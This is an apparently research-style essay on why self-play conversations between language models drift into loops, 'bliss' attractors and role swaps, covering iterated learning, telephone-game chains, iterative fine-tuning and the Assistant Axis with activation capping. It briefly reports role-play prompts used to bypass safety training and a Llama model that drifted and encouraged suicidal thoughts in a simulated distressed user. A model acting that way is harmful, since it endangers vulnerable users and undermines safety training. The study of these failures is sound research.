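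The reader who compressed the transcripts also included the Olmo checkpoints, which gives a rough measure of repetition for the Think line:

| Stage | Files | How much they shrank |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13 | 17- to 54-fold |
| DPO | 1 | 16-fold |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 15- to 17-fold |

The order was the same for OLMo 2, at 20-fold after SFT, 17-fold after DPO and 15-fold for the final model. But the measure is noisy. Four files from the same SFT step of Olmo 3 ranged from 17-fold to 54-fold, and DPO has only one file.

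In these runs, the worst loops appeared before preference training, and DPO reduced them, which does not fit the idea that preference training is the main cause of attractors. In the Instruct line, DPO cut the variety across separate answers by 23% in the smaller model but made the larger model's conversations more varied. The difference in size could matter, but a loss of variety across answers need not make conversations more repetitive.

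Repetition may have fallen because DPO teaches a model to avoid answers that judges dislike, which probably include repetitive ones. The Instruct line's DPO data also included preferences about multi-turn conversations, which may have helped, though repetition fell in the Think line as well.

The runs don't show whether SFT created the loops, because the post reports no self-play by the base model. Its author suspects that models in an attractor are reverting to base-model behaviour.

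### Varied answers and varied conversations are different quantities

Variety across answers and looping within an answer are separate quantities. A model that always recites the digits of pi has no variety across answers, but it never loops. If a model instead picks one of 1,000 words at random and repeats it forever, every answer is a loop even though there are about 10 bits of variety across answers.

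Next-token entropy is a third quantity. A commenter on *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse* points out that it could have been normal in the wedding-party model, because there are many ways to tell a story that ends in a wedding.

*Verbalized Sampling* directly compares the first two. Jokes that assistants wrote in separate conversations scored 30.0 out of 100 for variety of meaning, while jokes requested one after another in a single conversation scored 57.6. Having their own earlier jokes in context made the models' output more varied. For poems and stories, the gain was only about four points. Self-conditioning can therefore work against mode collapse when the model is instructed to produce something new, but open-ended self-play includes no such instruction.

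Mode collapse could cause loops only if the model gave the same few replies to different messages. Suppose a model has one fixed reply to each message, chosen at random from K possibilities, and responds only to the latest message. The first repeat then comes after about 1.25√K messages on average, and the conversation cycles from there. That is about 125 messages with 10,000 possible replies and about 13 with 100.

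In this simplified picture, a model that always gives the same answer to a question will repeat itself soon only if K is also small. The studies of Olmo 3 and of metaphors measure the variety of replies to one prompt, so they provide little evidence about K. Skobelev and colleagues mention earlier work in which RLHF reduced variety both within and across prompts for summarising, but made no meaningful difference for following instructions.

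The Olmo conversations suggest how K could change separately. "I'm here to help" is an acceptable reply to almost any message, including itself, so a model that relies on it after SFT would loop almost at once. DPO could make such replies rarer, which raises K, while also making the answers to any one question more alike. To check this, researchers could send each checkpoint many different self-play messages and count the distinct replies.

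## How can a bias too small to notice take over a long conversation?

A model's individual answers may not show where its conversations will end up. When Claude is asked about flatworm genetics, it answers the question with no detectable spirituality. In *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Scott Alexander argues that Claude nonetheless has a slight bias towards spiritual subjects, and that this bias accumulates when the model keeps responding to its own output.

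Alexander compares this to an experiment with images. Gene Kogan gave ChatGPT a well-known photograph and asked for the same scene five seconds later, then repeated the request hundreds of times, using each new image as the next input. The scene developed plausibly at first, but by the end only grotesque caricatures of Black people remained. The same thing happens if the instruction is just to reproduce the image, which the model can't do exactly.

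Alexander suggests that the model has a slight bias towards drawing diverse people. Developers may have added it after early image models drew almost only white people, or the model may have learned it from its training data. Each copy moves a little in that direction, and the next copy starts from there. The images show that some small error compounds, but not which one. If each copy came out slightly darker than the last, that would also build up, without any bias about people.

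Alexander supposes that Anthropic trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate and open-minded, and that Claude generalised this into the character of a hippie, but calls this "just a theory". Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish discussed it with the magazine Asterisk in *Claude Finds God*, and Bowman thought it was about right. In Bowman's version, models learn during fine-tuning to make conversations warmer and more curious, and 50 rounds of this produce mantras and spiral emoji.

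### How much carries over

The argument depends on how much of a theme passes from one message to the next. Let x(t) be the level of a theme in message t, from 0 (absent) to 1 (the whole message). Let a be the carry-over, the fraction of that level that the next message keeps, and let b be the small amount the model adds by itself:

x(t+1) = a × x(t) + b

If a is below 1, the level stops changing when x = ax + b, which gives x = b/(1 − a). A conversation that starts without the theme reaches b(1 − a^t)/(1 − a) after t messages. With a bias of 0.01:

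| Carry-over (a) | After 10 messages | After 30 | After 100 | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the level grows faster and faster until it reaches the maximum. When a is below 1, doubling the bias doubles the final level (up to the maximum), but raising a from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies that level by ten. A bias of 0.01 would be very hard to detect in a single message, and whether it ever matters depends mostly on a.

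The same formula describes fading. When the carry-over a is 0.9, a conversation that starts at 0.5 falls to 0.1. In Ko and Geiping's neutral debates, stated opinions stayed at each model's own level instead of growing more extreme, which is consistent with a carry-over below 1.

When a is above 1, the starting point can decide the outcome. Negative levels here represent an opposite theme. With a at 1.1 and b at 0.01, there is an unstable balance point at −0.1. Conversations that start above it move further and further towards the theme, while those that start below it move towards the opposite theme. Starting conversations with a strong opposite lean would therefore help distinguish the two cases.

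Bowman informally tried something similar, writing opening prompts intended to produce the kind of dark prophecy that fills some online conversations between Claude models. Almost none appeared, while the bliss state kept turning up. This suggests that the opening tone fades, although Bowman also says that prompts can steer a conversation away from bliss.

### Chains of learners

Research on how languages evolve includes a theory of similar processes, called iterated learning. A learner infers a language from examples and then produces examples for the next learner, who does the same. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) works out where such a chain ends if all learners use Bayes' rule and share one prior, the probability they give each language before seeing any examples.

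Suppose there are two languages, A and B, and the prior gives A 60%. If learners sample, choosing each language with the probability they assign to it after seeing their examples, the chain converges on the prior. In the long run 60% of learners speak A, whatever the first one spoke, so the chain fully reveals the bias but doesn't amplify it. This happens because each learner applies the prior again, while the influence of the first examples fades.

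The result changes if learners always choose the most likely language. Suppose each learner sees one example, half of all examples fit both languages, and 5% of the speakers' choices are errors. When the example fits both languages, the learner chooses A because its prior is 60%. Otherwise the learner follows the example, which outweighs the prior. A learner taught by a speaker of B therefore learns A with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525, and one taught by a speaker of A learns B with probability 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. The long-run share of A is 0.525/(0.525 + 0.025), or about 95%.

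The prior only settles the ambiguous cases here, so a prior of 51% has the same effect as one of 60%:

| Prior for A | Sampling | Choosing the likeliest, half of examples ambiguous | Choosing the likeliest, a tenth ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 95% | 76% |
| 60% | 60% | 95% | 76% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 76% |

Choosing the most likely option usually exaggerates a bias, but in the bottom right cell a strong bias gets weaker because most examples are informative and the learners follow them, errors included.

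*Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths, 2007) found that passing language from learner to learner can turn weak biases into strong universal features. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) adds that in the 2007 model, the strength of the bias made no difference, but the bias was exaggerated more when learners had less data. An open-ended conversation between two copies of a model may be similar, because an invitation to talk about anything rules out very little, so a slight preference can decide what comes next.

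### Do language models sample or choose the likeliest option?

Greedy decoding resembles a learner who always chooses the most likely option, and sampling at temperature 1 resembles one who picks options in proportion to their probability. But even at temperature 1, a model can put nearly all its probability on one answer.

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) tested this with coins. Cui and Yu told a model how many of ten flips had come up heads and asked it to predict the number of heads in 100. A program then simulated ten flips of a coin with the predicted share of heads, and the model used the new result to predict again. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) had used similar chains to infer a model's prior. The coin chains in that earlier paper ended near all heads or all tails, as if the model's prior favored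 completely biased coins.

Cui and Yu show that a model with no such expectation could produce the same result. Suppose it sees seven heads in ten flips and simply predicts 70 in 100. Chance then moves the count up or down each round until it reaches 0 or 10. It stays there, because a predicted rate of 0% produces no heads and a rate of 100% produces no tails. The average count across chains remains seven, so 70% of chains must end at all heads and 30% at all tails. GPT-4o mini's chains depended on the starting count in this way.

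GPT-4o's chains consistently ended at all heads. Cui and Yu found that the model avoided predicting zero heads, so a chain could leave all tails but not all heads. A small aversion that applied in only one situation therefore determined where the chains ended. Alexander proposes something very similar for Claude.

Two Claude models, by contrast, settled around half heads wherever they started. When the task was to predict how long a person of a given age would live, the starting point had no lasting effect on any of the six models' estimates. Cui and Yu take this as a sign of sampling, but a fixed rule that moved every estimate slightly towards the middle would produce the same result. Either way, the same model can behave differently on different tasks.

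A process can reach an extreme without any initial bias, but then different runs should end at different extremes. Most of Opus 4's open-ended conversations ended in the same bliss state, and that consistency is better evidence of a bias than how extreme the state is.

The comparison with iterated learning is limited because a learner in the chain sees only the latest examples, while two copies of a model have their whole conversation in context. If an ideal Bayesian model sampled each message given the full history, early messages would shift its beliefs, later messages would reflect those beliefs, and the conversation would settle on one language. With a 60% prior on language A, about 60% of conversations would settle on A and 40% on B. This follows from the chain rule, since sampling a conversation message by message gives the same distribution as choosing a language from the prior at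 the start and keeping to it.

Sampling therefore doesn't exaggerate the prior in this case either. If most conversations end in bliss, either something sharpens the model's choices or the model already assigns a high probability to bliss in a long conversation between two AIs. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* warns that real networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners.

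### The telephone game

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač et al., 2024) measured this kind of drift. Each chain started with one of 20 human-written texts, including scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. A model received the text with an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it, and passed only its output to the next copy of the model. Each chain ran for 50 steps, with five chains for every combination of text, instruction and model. The six models included GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B.

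The researchers tracked toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each property, they fitted a line that predicts its value at the end of a chain from its value in the original text:

end = I + s × start

This is the same recurrence, except that each step now represents 50 steps. Perez and colleagues call I/(1 − s) the attractor's position and 1 − s its strength. Toxicity had significantly stronger attractors than the other three properties, and their position was close to zero.

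A strong attractor in this sense has low carry-over, whereas Alexander's argument depends on high carry-over. If s is 0.5 over 50 steps, the carry-over per step is about 0.986, enough to magnify a small bias about 70-fold. Toxicity had a much lower carry-over and quickly fell towards zero. The models' bias against toxic language is also visible in a single answer, so toxicity, the strongest attractor in the study, is a poor example of a hidden bias building up.

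Comparing the first step with later ones gives better evidence of accumulation. For most combinations of model, task and property, later texts differed more and more clearly from the first step's texts. When the models were told to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step but much more toxic after nine.

Open-ended instructions had a stronger pull. On the strength scale, which runs from 0 to 1, "continue" scored 0.22 to 0.42 higher than "rephrase", with "take inspiration" in between. For example, one starting text was a furious message to a former friend who had accused the writer of lying and mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, it was still a message ending the friendship, but a more polite one. Under "take inspiration" it became advice about authentic relationships, and under "continue"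 it became a loving, grateful tribute to a dead friend.

Part of this difference comes from the instructions. A model told to rephrase has to preserve the meaning, while a model told to "continue" passes on only its new text, so the original message disappears after the first step. To separate the effect of freedom from these differences, Perez and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B for changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom again strengthened the attractors, except for length.

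The strength score measures how little a chain's ending depends on its start, so even endings scattered at random would get the highest possible score. With the Llama 3 models, positivity values split into two groups, and a single position could fall between them and describe neither.

The researchers also compared base and assistant versions of two models. Post-training strengthened the attraction towards low toxicity but hardly changed the attractor positions for toxicity and positivity, so a drift towards pleasant text does not have to come from post-training.

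Chains that alternated between Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B test the recurrence. If each model follows its own version of the recurrence, with a carry-over between 0 and 1, the mixed chain must settle at a weighted average of the two models' usual levels. The estimated levels often fell between the two, but not always. Some of the exceptions may be estimation errors, but they could also mean that a linear recurrence is too simple.

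### Why do some conversations end in silence?

Clara Collier, one of the interviewers in *Claude Finds God*, objected to Alexander's account. If each copy exaggerates what the other has just written, the conversation should become increasingly manic, but it calms down. Bowman describes transcripts that go from mania to peace and then to many turns that are empty except for perhaps a single candle emoji. Fish calls these shifts phase changes and notes that if the copies had only reinforced the early subject, they would have produced ever deeper philosophy.

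The objection holds against the simple recurrence. If the carry-over is between 0 and 1, a level that starts at zero can only rise towards its limit. If the carry-over is above 1, the level keeps rising until it reaches the maximum.

However, two accumulating tendencies can together produce a rise and then a fall. Suppose warmth and the tendency to wind down both follow the recurrence, but warmth builds up quickly, as 1 − 0.8^t, and the tendency to wind down builds up slowly, as 1 − 0.95^t. If the visible excitement is warmth minus the tendency to wind down, it is 0.45 after five messages, 0.49 after ten, 0.21 after 30 and 0.08 after 50.

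Some independent evidence points to a tendency to wind down. Copies of Opus 4 that could end their conversation did so after about seven turns, well before these conversations usually fall silent. When the copies have to keep replying, a growing tendency to finish can appear only as shorter and emptier messages.

But adding a second tendency makes the explanation more flexible, and with enough tendencies it could fit any ending. To test this explanation, researchers would need to choose what to measure in advance and score each quantity separately in every message. If the explanation is right, signs of winding down should already be increasing while the excitement is still growing.

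### Which bias wins?

Fish was not surprised that two copies of a model would push some tendency to an extreme, but was surprised that it was so often the spiritual one. Fish suggests that this tendency may be slightly stronger than Claude's others.

It is hard to predict from single answers which theme will dominate a long conversation, because a theme's final level depends on its carry-over as well as its initial bias. Under the recurrence, a theme with a bias of 0.03 and a carry-over of 0.5 settles at 0.06, while one with a bias of 0.01 and a carry-over of 0.95 settles at 0.2. The second theme is harder to notice at first but ends up more than three times as prominent.

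Alexander reports that concern for animals is Claude's most consistent trait, yet Opus 4's conversations usually ended in talk of cosmic unity, not animal welfare. The theory can explain this if spiritual talk carries over from one turn to the next better than talk about animals does. This is plausible because thanks invite more thanks and a statement about oneness is easy to agree with, but Alexander doesn't measure carry-over for either theme.

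Measuring this bias would make the theory much easier to test. Researchers could give a model messages with different amounts of a theme and fit a line to the amount in its replies. The slope estimates a and the intercept estimates b. Researchers could use these estimates for each theme to predict which one should dominate after 30 turns, then check the prediction with self-play. Perez and colleagues did something similar in their telephone games. They used the first ten steps to predict the state after 50, and judged from plots that the method worked.

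The carry-over may not be constant in conversations. Bowman says that copies given a subject discuss it to a natural stopping point, express gratitude, and only then move into bliss. Having a subject to discuss seems to suppress the spiritual lean, which would make the carry-over depend on the stage of the conversation.

### Repeated training on a model's own text

If small biases always grew in a loop, they should also grow when developers train a model on its own output. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* with seven traits, including a mystical "bliss" style, superstitious optimism and flattery. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) They fine-tuned a model to have one trait, had it answer a set of questions, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the answers. They then repeated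 the cycle with each new model. Another model scored the trait from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a rise of at least 15 points by the fourth cycle or later as amplification.

With supervised fine-tuning, the traits mostly faded or held steady. Given enough data, the bliss style lasted for 20 cycles without growing. Amplification was rare and easily disrupted. In one set-up, the optimism trait grew when the first model was trained on 24 examples and faded when it was trained on 26. When base models learned from free-form documents, amplification appeared in 12 of 270 runs.

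The recurrence helps explain these results. The researchers added the traits artificially, so each trait starts at a high level in a model with little bias of its own towards it. With a small b, the level should fall if the carry-over is below 1, though it should last if the carry-over is close to 1. The experiment is therefore a weak test of what happens to a bias the model already has. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes an earlier proof that repeated self-training strengthens biases in a model's prior if the model's in-context learning is approximately Bayesian.

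Preference training gave a different result when each cycle started from the previous cycle's weights. Roe and colleagues used DPO to make each model prefer the latest model's answers to the original model's. Optimism and bliss grew over a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. Each cycle pushed the weights further in the same direction, which resembles a carry-over of 1 with a positive bias. The penalty for moving away from a reference model did not prevent this, because the reference was updated along with the model. The penalty therefore limited only how far the model moved in each cycle. When every cycle started from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared.

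Amplification usually made the text worse. In one supervised run, the optimistic model's answers became almost entirely lucky emoji. The DPO models stayed more coherent, but their sentences became very short. This looks a lot like the end of some of Claude's conversations, although a different process causes it.

Retraining changes the model's weights, unlike self-play. It also averages over many separate answers, so one odd answer has little influence on the next model. In self-play, an odd message stays in the context and can redirect everything after it. Roe and colleagues' models also answered requests for advice on topics such as work and health, and each answer started from a new question the model had not written.

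## What difference does it make that no user or outside world is present?

In ordinary use a person supplies new questions, as Roe and colleagues did in their experiments, but in self-play nobody does. Removing the user removes new information, correction and the normal form of a conversation all at once.

New information is anything the model could not have produced from its weights and the existing context, such as an error message, a document or a tool's result. People get some new information from their own bodies. One commenter on the LessWrong post with the climbing conversation suggested that even two people cut off from everything else would keep changing the subject because of needs such as food, warmth and sleep.

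A user's correction can contain very little information, as in "No, shorter," and still counter the direction a conversation is taking. A copy of the same model probably tends in the same direction and is more likely to agree.

The form changes because post-training teaches a model to answer people, but in self-play each copy reads an assistant's answer instead of a person's request. In one of GPT-5.2's conversations, a copy asked the other to describe its job so it could tailor a career plan. The other replied that it had no job and asked the first copy the same question. The first copy then answered "engineering" and drew up the projects itself.

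### One interruption or a steady supply

In the earlier two-state example, ordinary text had a 0.01 chance per step of entering a loop, and the loop had a 0.001 chance per step of ending. If someone breaks the loop once, the process produces ordinary text for an average of 100 steps, then returns to the loop for an average of 1,000. If outside input instead raises the chance of leaving the loop to 0.011 per step, the share of time spent in the loop falls from 91% to 48%.

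A single interruption has a lasting effect only if it moves the process into a different attractor's basin. Otherwise, the input has to keep arriving for as long as the pull of the original attractor persists. Kong and colleagues inserted unrelated passages every 30 rounds, but these diverted conversations only temporarily.

For a theme that builds up gradually, outside input lowers the carry-over. Suppose that a fraction g of the text the model responds to comes from outside and contains none of the theme. The recurrence for the level of the theme then becomes:

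x(t+1) = a × (1 − g) × x(t) + b

With a bias b of 0.01, as before, the theme settles at these levels:

| Share of text from outside | Carry-over 0.9 | Carry-over 0.99 | Carry-over 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

When half the text comes from outside, the carry-over has little effect. Models that behave very differently when left alone could therefore look alike in ordinary use. But the calculation assumes that the outside text is free of the theme, and a user who also writes enthusiastically about the theme strengthens it.

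### When a model plays the user

The LessWrong post describes an experiment in which one copy of a model played a user. This was meant to restore the normal form of a conversation and was expected to weaken the attractors.

The user that Grok played was bored at work and wanted help with pivot tables. Several turns later, the two copies were trading fantasy football tips, video game boss fights, recipes and playlists. They wrote in capital letters and strings of emoji, and their tone grew more excited with each message. Claude's conversation also involved a spreadsheet, but it ended with hearts and repeated goodbyes, as the user Claude played narrated the laptop closing.

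With the user role, the copies talked about everyday subjects instead of Grok's mysticism and Claude's own experience. The conversations still developed in much the same way, with Grok escalating and Claude spending its last messages saying goodbye. The two files may have been slightly less repetitive, since they shrank about tenfold under compression, compared with about 12-fold for the same Claude model in ordinary self-play and 12- to 15-fold for Grok.

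These runs provide little evidence about the effect of new information, because the played user had no real spreadsheet and could add nothing that the other copy couldn't have invented. They are also a weak test of the normal form, because assistants are poor at playing users. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a base model on the users' side of about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT, then compared the resulting model, UserLM-8b, with assistants playing users.

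One of their tests measured whether a simulated user stays in its role. The user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. A simulated user that then picks an answer has slipped into the assistant's role. Another test scored how closely the point where the simulated user ended a conversation matched the point where the real person had ended it, with 100 as a perfect score.

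| Model playing the user | Stayed in the user's role | Score for ending conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 80% | 15 |
| Llama 3 8B, assistant version | 63% | 4 |
| UserLM-8b | 94% | 64 |

The role test is somewhat harsh, since a real person might also guess at an answer. Naous and colleagues give no human score for comparison. The scores for ending conversations are more relevant to Claude's farewells. An assistant playing a user rarely ends the conversation, while real users typically just leave.

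The quality of a simulated user also matters when developers train assistants on simulated conversations. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compared two assistants in use by real people. The one trained with a learned user model won 57% of comparisons against the one trained with a role-played user. An assistant that plays a user is therefore a poor substitute for the person missing from self-play. Repeating the Grok and Claude runs with UserLM-8b as the user would be a fairer test.

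### Outside information does not keep agents in their roles

*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studied conversations where outside information did come in. One model acted as a customer and another as a seller of hotel rooms, cars or supplies. The sellers could use tools to look up what was available, and each side had private goals.

Across more than 2,500 conversations, agents often took on their partner's role. In one, a customer began to speak as the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. Agents switched roles in 5% to 70% of completed conversations, depending on the model and the kind of sale. Another model judged the transcripts and agreed with human reviewers on 91% of a sample of 150.

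So facts about rooms and prices did not prevent drift, although the models drifted towards their partner's role rather than into a loop. Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that a human partner would normally notice and correct such a slip. This is plausible, but their experiment had no human partners for comparison. They also stress that the slip came late, at turn 7.6 on average, but most conversations ended before turn 10, so it could hardly have come much later.

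Models playing customers slipped out of role more often than models playing sellers. Role mismatch would explain this, because post-training teaches a model to serve people, which doesn't fit the customer role. But the sellers also had the tools for looking up stock, so a steadier supply of facts may have helped them stay in role.

In another experiment, Shekkizhar and colleagues separated the two explanations better by requiring each agent to state its role in every message. This added no facts about the sale, yet GPT and Claude models then slipped out of role in only about 9% of conversations. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the overall rates, 33% for reasoning models and 38% for others, include Gemini models, which slipped often and were not in this experiment. Telling customers only once, at the start, that the hotel's success was not their responsibility worked less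 well than this repeated reminder. Gemini 2.5 Flash slipped in 64% to 73% of conversations across all versions of the instructions.

Role mismatch can't explain every loop, because base models also loop and have no assistant role. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, two base models started from sentences taken from sources such as novels, news reports and scientific papers, and 35 of their 50 exchanges became repetitive within 25 turns. No version of the experiment added outside text during the exchanges, so we can't tell from it whether new information would have prevented the repetition.

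Conversations between two different models can also escalate. The forum post *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* describes a conversation between Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2, a model from another company, that began with consciousness and moved on to increasingly ornate talk of cosmic comedy. The post attributes such loops to the lack of anything that introduces variety, and a second model evidently doesn't always provide that variety.

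### Does the assistant character dissolve or intensify?

Researchers also disagree about what happens to the model when no user is present. Many think of an assistant as a character that the language model plays. In Anthropic's version of this idea, the persona selection model, the character's traits largely determine how the assistant behaves.

One LessWrong author suggests that a model loses its assistant character in self-play because the contexts are unlike those in post-training, which weakens the habits learned there until the model behaves like a base model again. To test this, the author ran self-play on the Olmo checkpoints and thought that the loops early in fine-tuning looked much like a base model's output.

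The copy of Claude Opus 4.5 that claimed to have been human all along gives the idea some support, since it seems to have been continuing a transcript instead of answering. When the author asked it in the same context whether it had been human, it said yes, but when pressed to say whether it was a human or Claude, it said Claude. The model had slipped out of the Claude character, but a person could easily bring it back by asking directly.

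Reversion explains the particular patterns less well. Olmo's loops after SFT consisted of thanks and offers of help, which are typical of an assistant, and GPT-5.2 kept offering to tailor plans. If these models had simply stopped acting as assistants, such phrases should have become rarer.

The opposing account starts from the argument in the essay *the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025) that developers specified the assistant character very thinly. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, nostalgebraist adds that most of the character's noticeable qualities came either from early human choices, perhaps thoughtless ones, or from the model filling in missing details. Describing the character as a text predictor makes the problem worse, because it refers back to the model without specifying what the character is like.

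A user normally hides this gap by giving the model something to help with. Without a user, two copies can build only on their shared traits and the fact that they are AIs. Astral Codex Ten proposes a feedback process in which small leanings accumulate. Together, these would exaggerate the character, whereas in the other account it dissolves.

As a remedy, nostalgebraist proposes writing a much fuller character, whose helpfulness follows from the rest of its personality. But a commenter on *the void* points out that Anthropic already trains Claude towards a rich set of characteristics, yet Claude Opus 4 has the best-known attractor of any model. A fuller character may give the copies more to exaggerate. Claude's character may also have still been too thin, and that possibility makes the account hard to refute without an independent measure of how fully a character has been specified.

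### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, developed a way to measure how far a model has moved from its assistant character. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in four steps:

1. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a bard, and asked it 240 questions in each role.
2. They kept the answers in which the model had taken on the role and averaged its activations, the numbers it computes internally at each token. This gave one list of numbers, or vector, for each role.
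3. They did the same for answers the model gave as its ordinary self.
4. They subtracted the average of the role vectors from the ordinary vector.

The result is a direction in activation space called the Assistant Axis. Projecting an answer's activations onto it gives the answer's position along the axis. Roles such as reviewer and consultant lie near the assistant's end, while ghosts, hermits and bards lie near the other. In a separate analysis of how the roles differ, they varied most along much the same direction in all three models.

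Lu and colleagues then pushed the models along the axis by adding a multiple of it to their activations. A moderate push away from the assistant made them more likely to take on another identity. Qwen, for example, invented a birthplace and years of work experience. A strong push made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

When Lu and colleagues pushed base models towards the assistant end of the axis, the models described themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often as having a spiritual purpose. Helpful and spiritual characters therefore both exist before post-training, and a model that stops being the assistant may revert to one of the others. That would fit the bliss state better than a reversion to formless text.

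However, the mystical style may partly reflect the choice of roles. Lu and colleagues drew up the list of roles with the help of Claude Sonnet 4, and it includes oracles, ghosts and leviathans. Moving away from the assistant means moving towards the average of that list, so a list of plumbers, referees and accountants might lead to a different style.

### Which conversations cause drift

To see when models drift by themselves, Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with another model playing the user. The models stayed near the assistant's end when the subject was coding or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or dealt with the nature of AI. This held for all three models tested, whichever of three other models played the user.

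Whether a partner in the user's role keeps a model in character therefore depends on what the partner says. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the models in character, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe inner experience made them drift out of it. Open-ended self-play between Claude models contains many such disclosures and demands, and almost no tasks.

The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next answer, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that answer had moved from the previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before. If so, a single practical question should bring a model that has drifted straight back to the assistant's end. But in self-play the latest message comes from another copy that may have drifted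 too, so each copy would keep the other from returning.

The regression doesn't establish that the latest message determines the model's position, because a message is also evidence of what kind of conversation it belongs to. A sentence about grief usually comes from a conversation that has been about grief for several turns, so it would predict the model's position even if only the earlier turns had affected it. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking the same coding question after ten turns of therapy and after ten turns of coding. If the model's position is the same in both cases, the earlier turns don't matter.

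### What limiting the movement does

Lu and colleagues also prevented drift directly, with a method they call activation capping. Let h be the activations at one layer, v the axis and τ the lowest position they allow. The method replaces h with:

h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If the position h · v is 3, the minimum is −2, so the method adds 2v and raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The position can therefore vary freely on the assistant's side of the limit but can't cross it. Capping one layer had too little effect, so the method caps 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

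Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that use role-play to bypass safety training, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues chose the best of many settings using these same measures, so the effect on new prompts may be somewhat smaller. Capping also mitigated a failure in one conversation, where Llama drifted while talking to a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged thoughts of suicide.

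Capping could also help decide between the two accounts of self-play. If a model has to leave the assistant character to reach its attractor, capping both copies should prevent it. If the attractor is an exaggerated form of the assistant, capping should make little difference. GPT-5.2's endless frameworks look like the work of a consultant, a role close to the assistant, so capping might well not stop them.

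### New information or normal roles?

The existing evidence doesn't show whether it matters more to have new information or a partner that isn't another assistant. When Anthropic had a user send "hi" over and over, Mythos Preview had a partner that was not another assistant but received no new information, and its replies still shrank to emoji. Shekkizhar and colleagues' agents received new information, but their partners were other assistants, and many of the agents lost their roles. Neither condition alone seems enough to prevent failure, although the two experiments measured different failures in different models.

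To compare the effects of outside information and the partner's role, researchers would need to vary them separately, using one model and one measure of drift. The partner could write like an assistant or like a real user, as UserLM-8b does, with or without receiving an unfamiliar document before each message. If information matters more, the documents should prevent drift whichever way the partner writes, whereas if roles matter more, a user-like partner should prevent it even without documents.

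The effect of correction needs a separate experimental condition, because inserting a document changes the subject without challenging anything already said. The partner could object whenever the conversation began to repeat itself, and in a comparison run it could make the same objections at random times. Both runs would contain the same outside text, so any difference between them would come from the timing of the correction.

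## Which differences between models does each mechanism predict, and which are found?

Two copies of Claude end in farewells, while two copies of GPT-5.2 keep refining frameworks. Neither pair has a user, so the missing user can't by itself explain the difference. Some of the five mechanisms mainly predict which models get stuck, and others predict what each one gets stuck on.

### Getting stuck, and what on

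Copying predicts loops but not their subject, since an induction head would sustain a loop about climbing as readily as one about consciousness. Feedback towards predictable text and a lack of outside input don't favour any subject either. Amplified bias predicts the subject but not word-for-word repetition, since two copies could express more and more gratitude in new words each time. Narrowing by post-training could affect both subject and repetition, because it makes some subjects more likely and may leave a model with so few different replies that it soon repeats one.

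Most of a model's runs can be on the same word without having reached a fixed point. In Vera Zúñiga's census of models with a two-token context, 82% of runs with Mamba 370M were on the word "first" when the count ended, but only 1% had reached a fixed point. With Pythia 160M, nearly all the runs on the most common endpoint had settled there.

Fiction shows a similar separation. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) analyzed 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages. With an ordinary prompt, two characters picked at random from one model's stories had a 7.3% chance of sharing a name. When the prompt listed overused names to avoid, the models concentrated on other names instead, so the tendency to concentrate persisted without the usual names. The stories were separate, so the models weren't copying from earlier ones.

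### The predictions

If errors in the model make text more predictable, larger models should narrow less because they make smaller errors, and lower temperatures should strengthen the narrowing. If copying circuits cause the loops, both base models and assistants should loop, because these circuits form during base training. It also shouldn't matter who wrote the text being copied.

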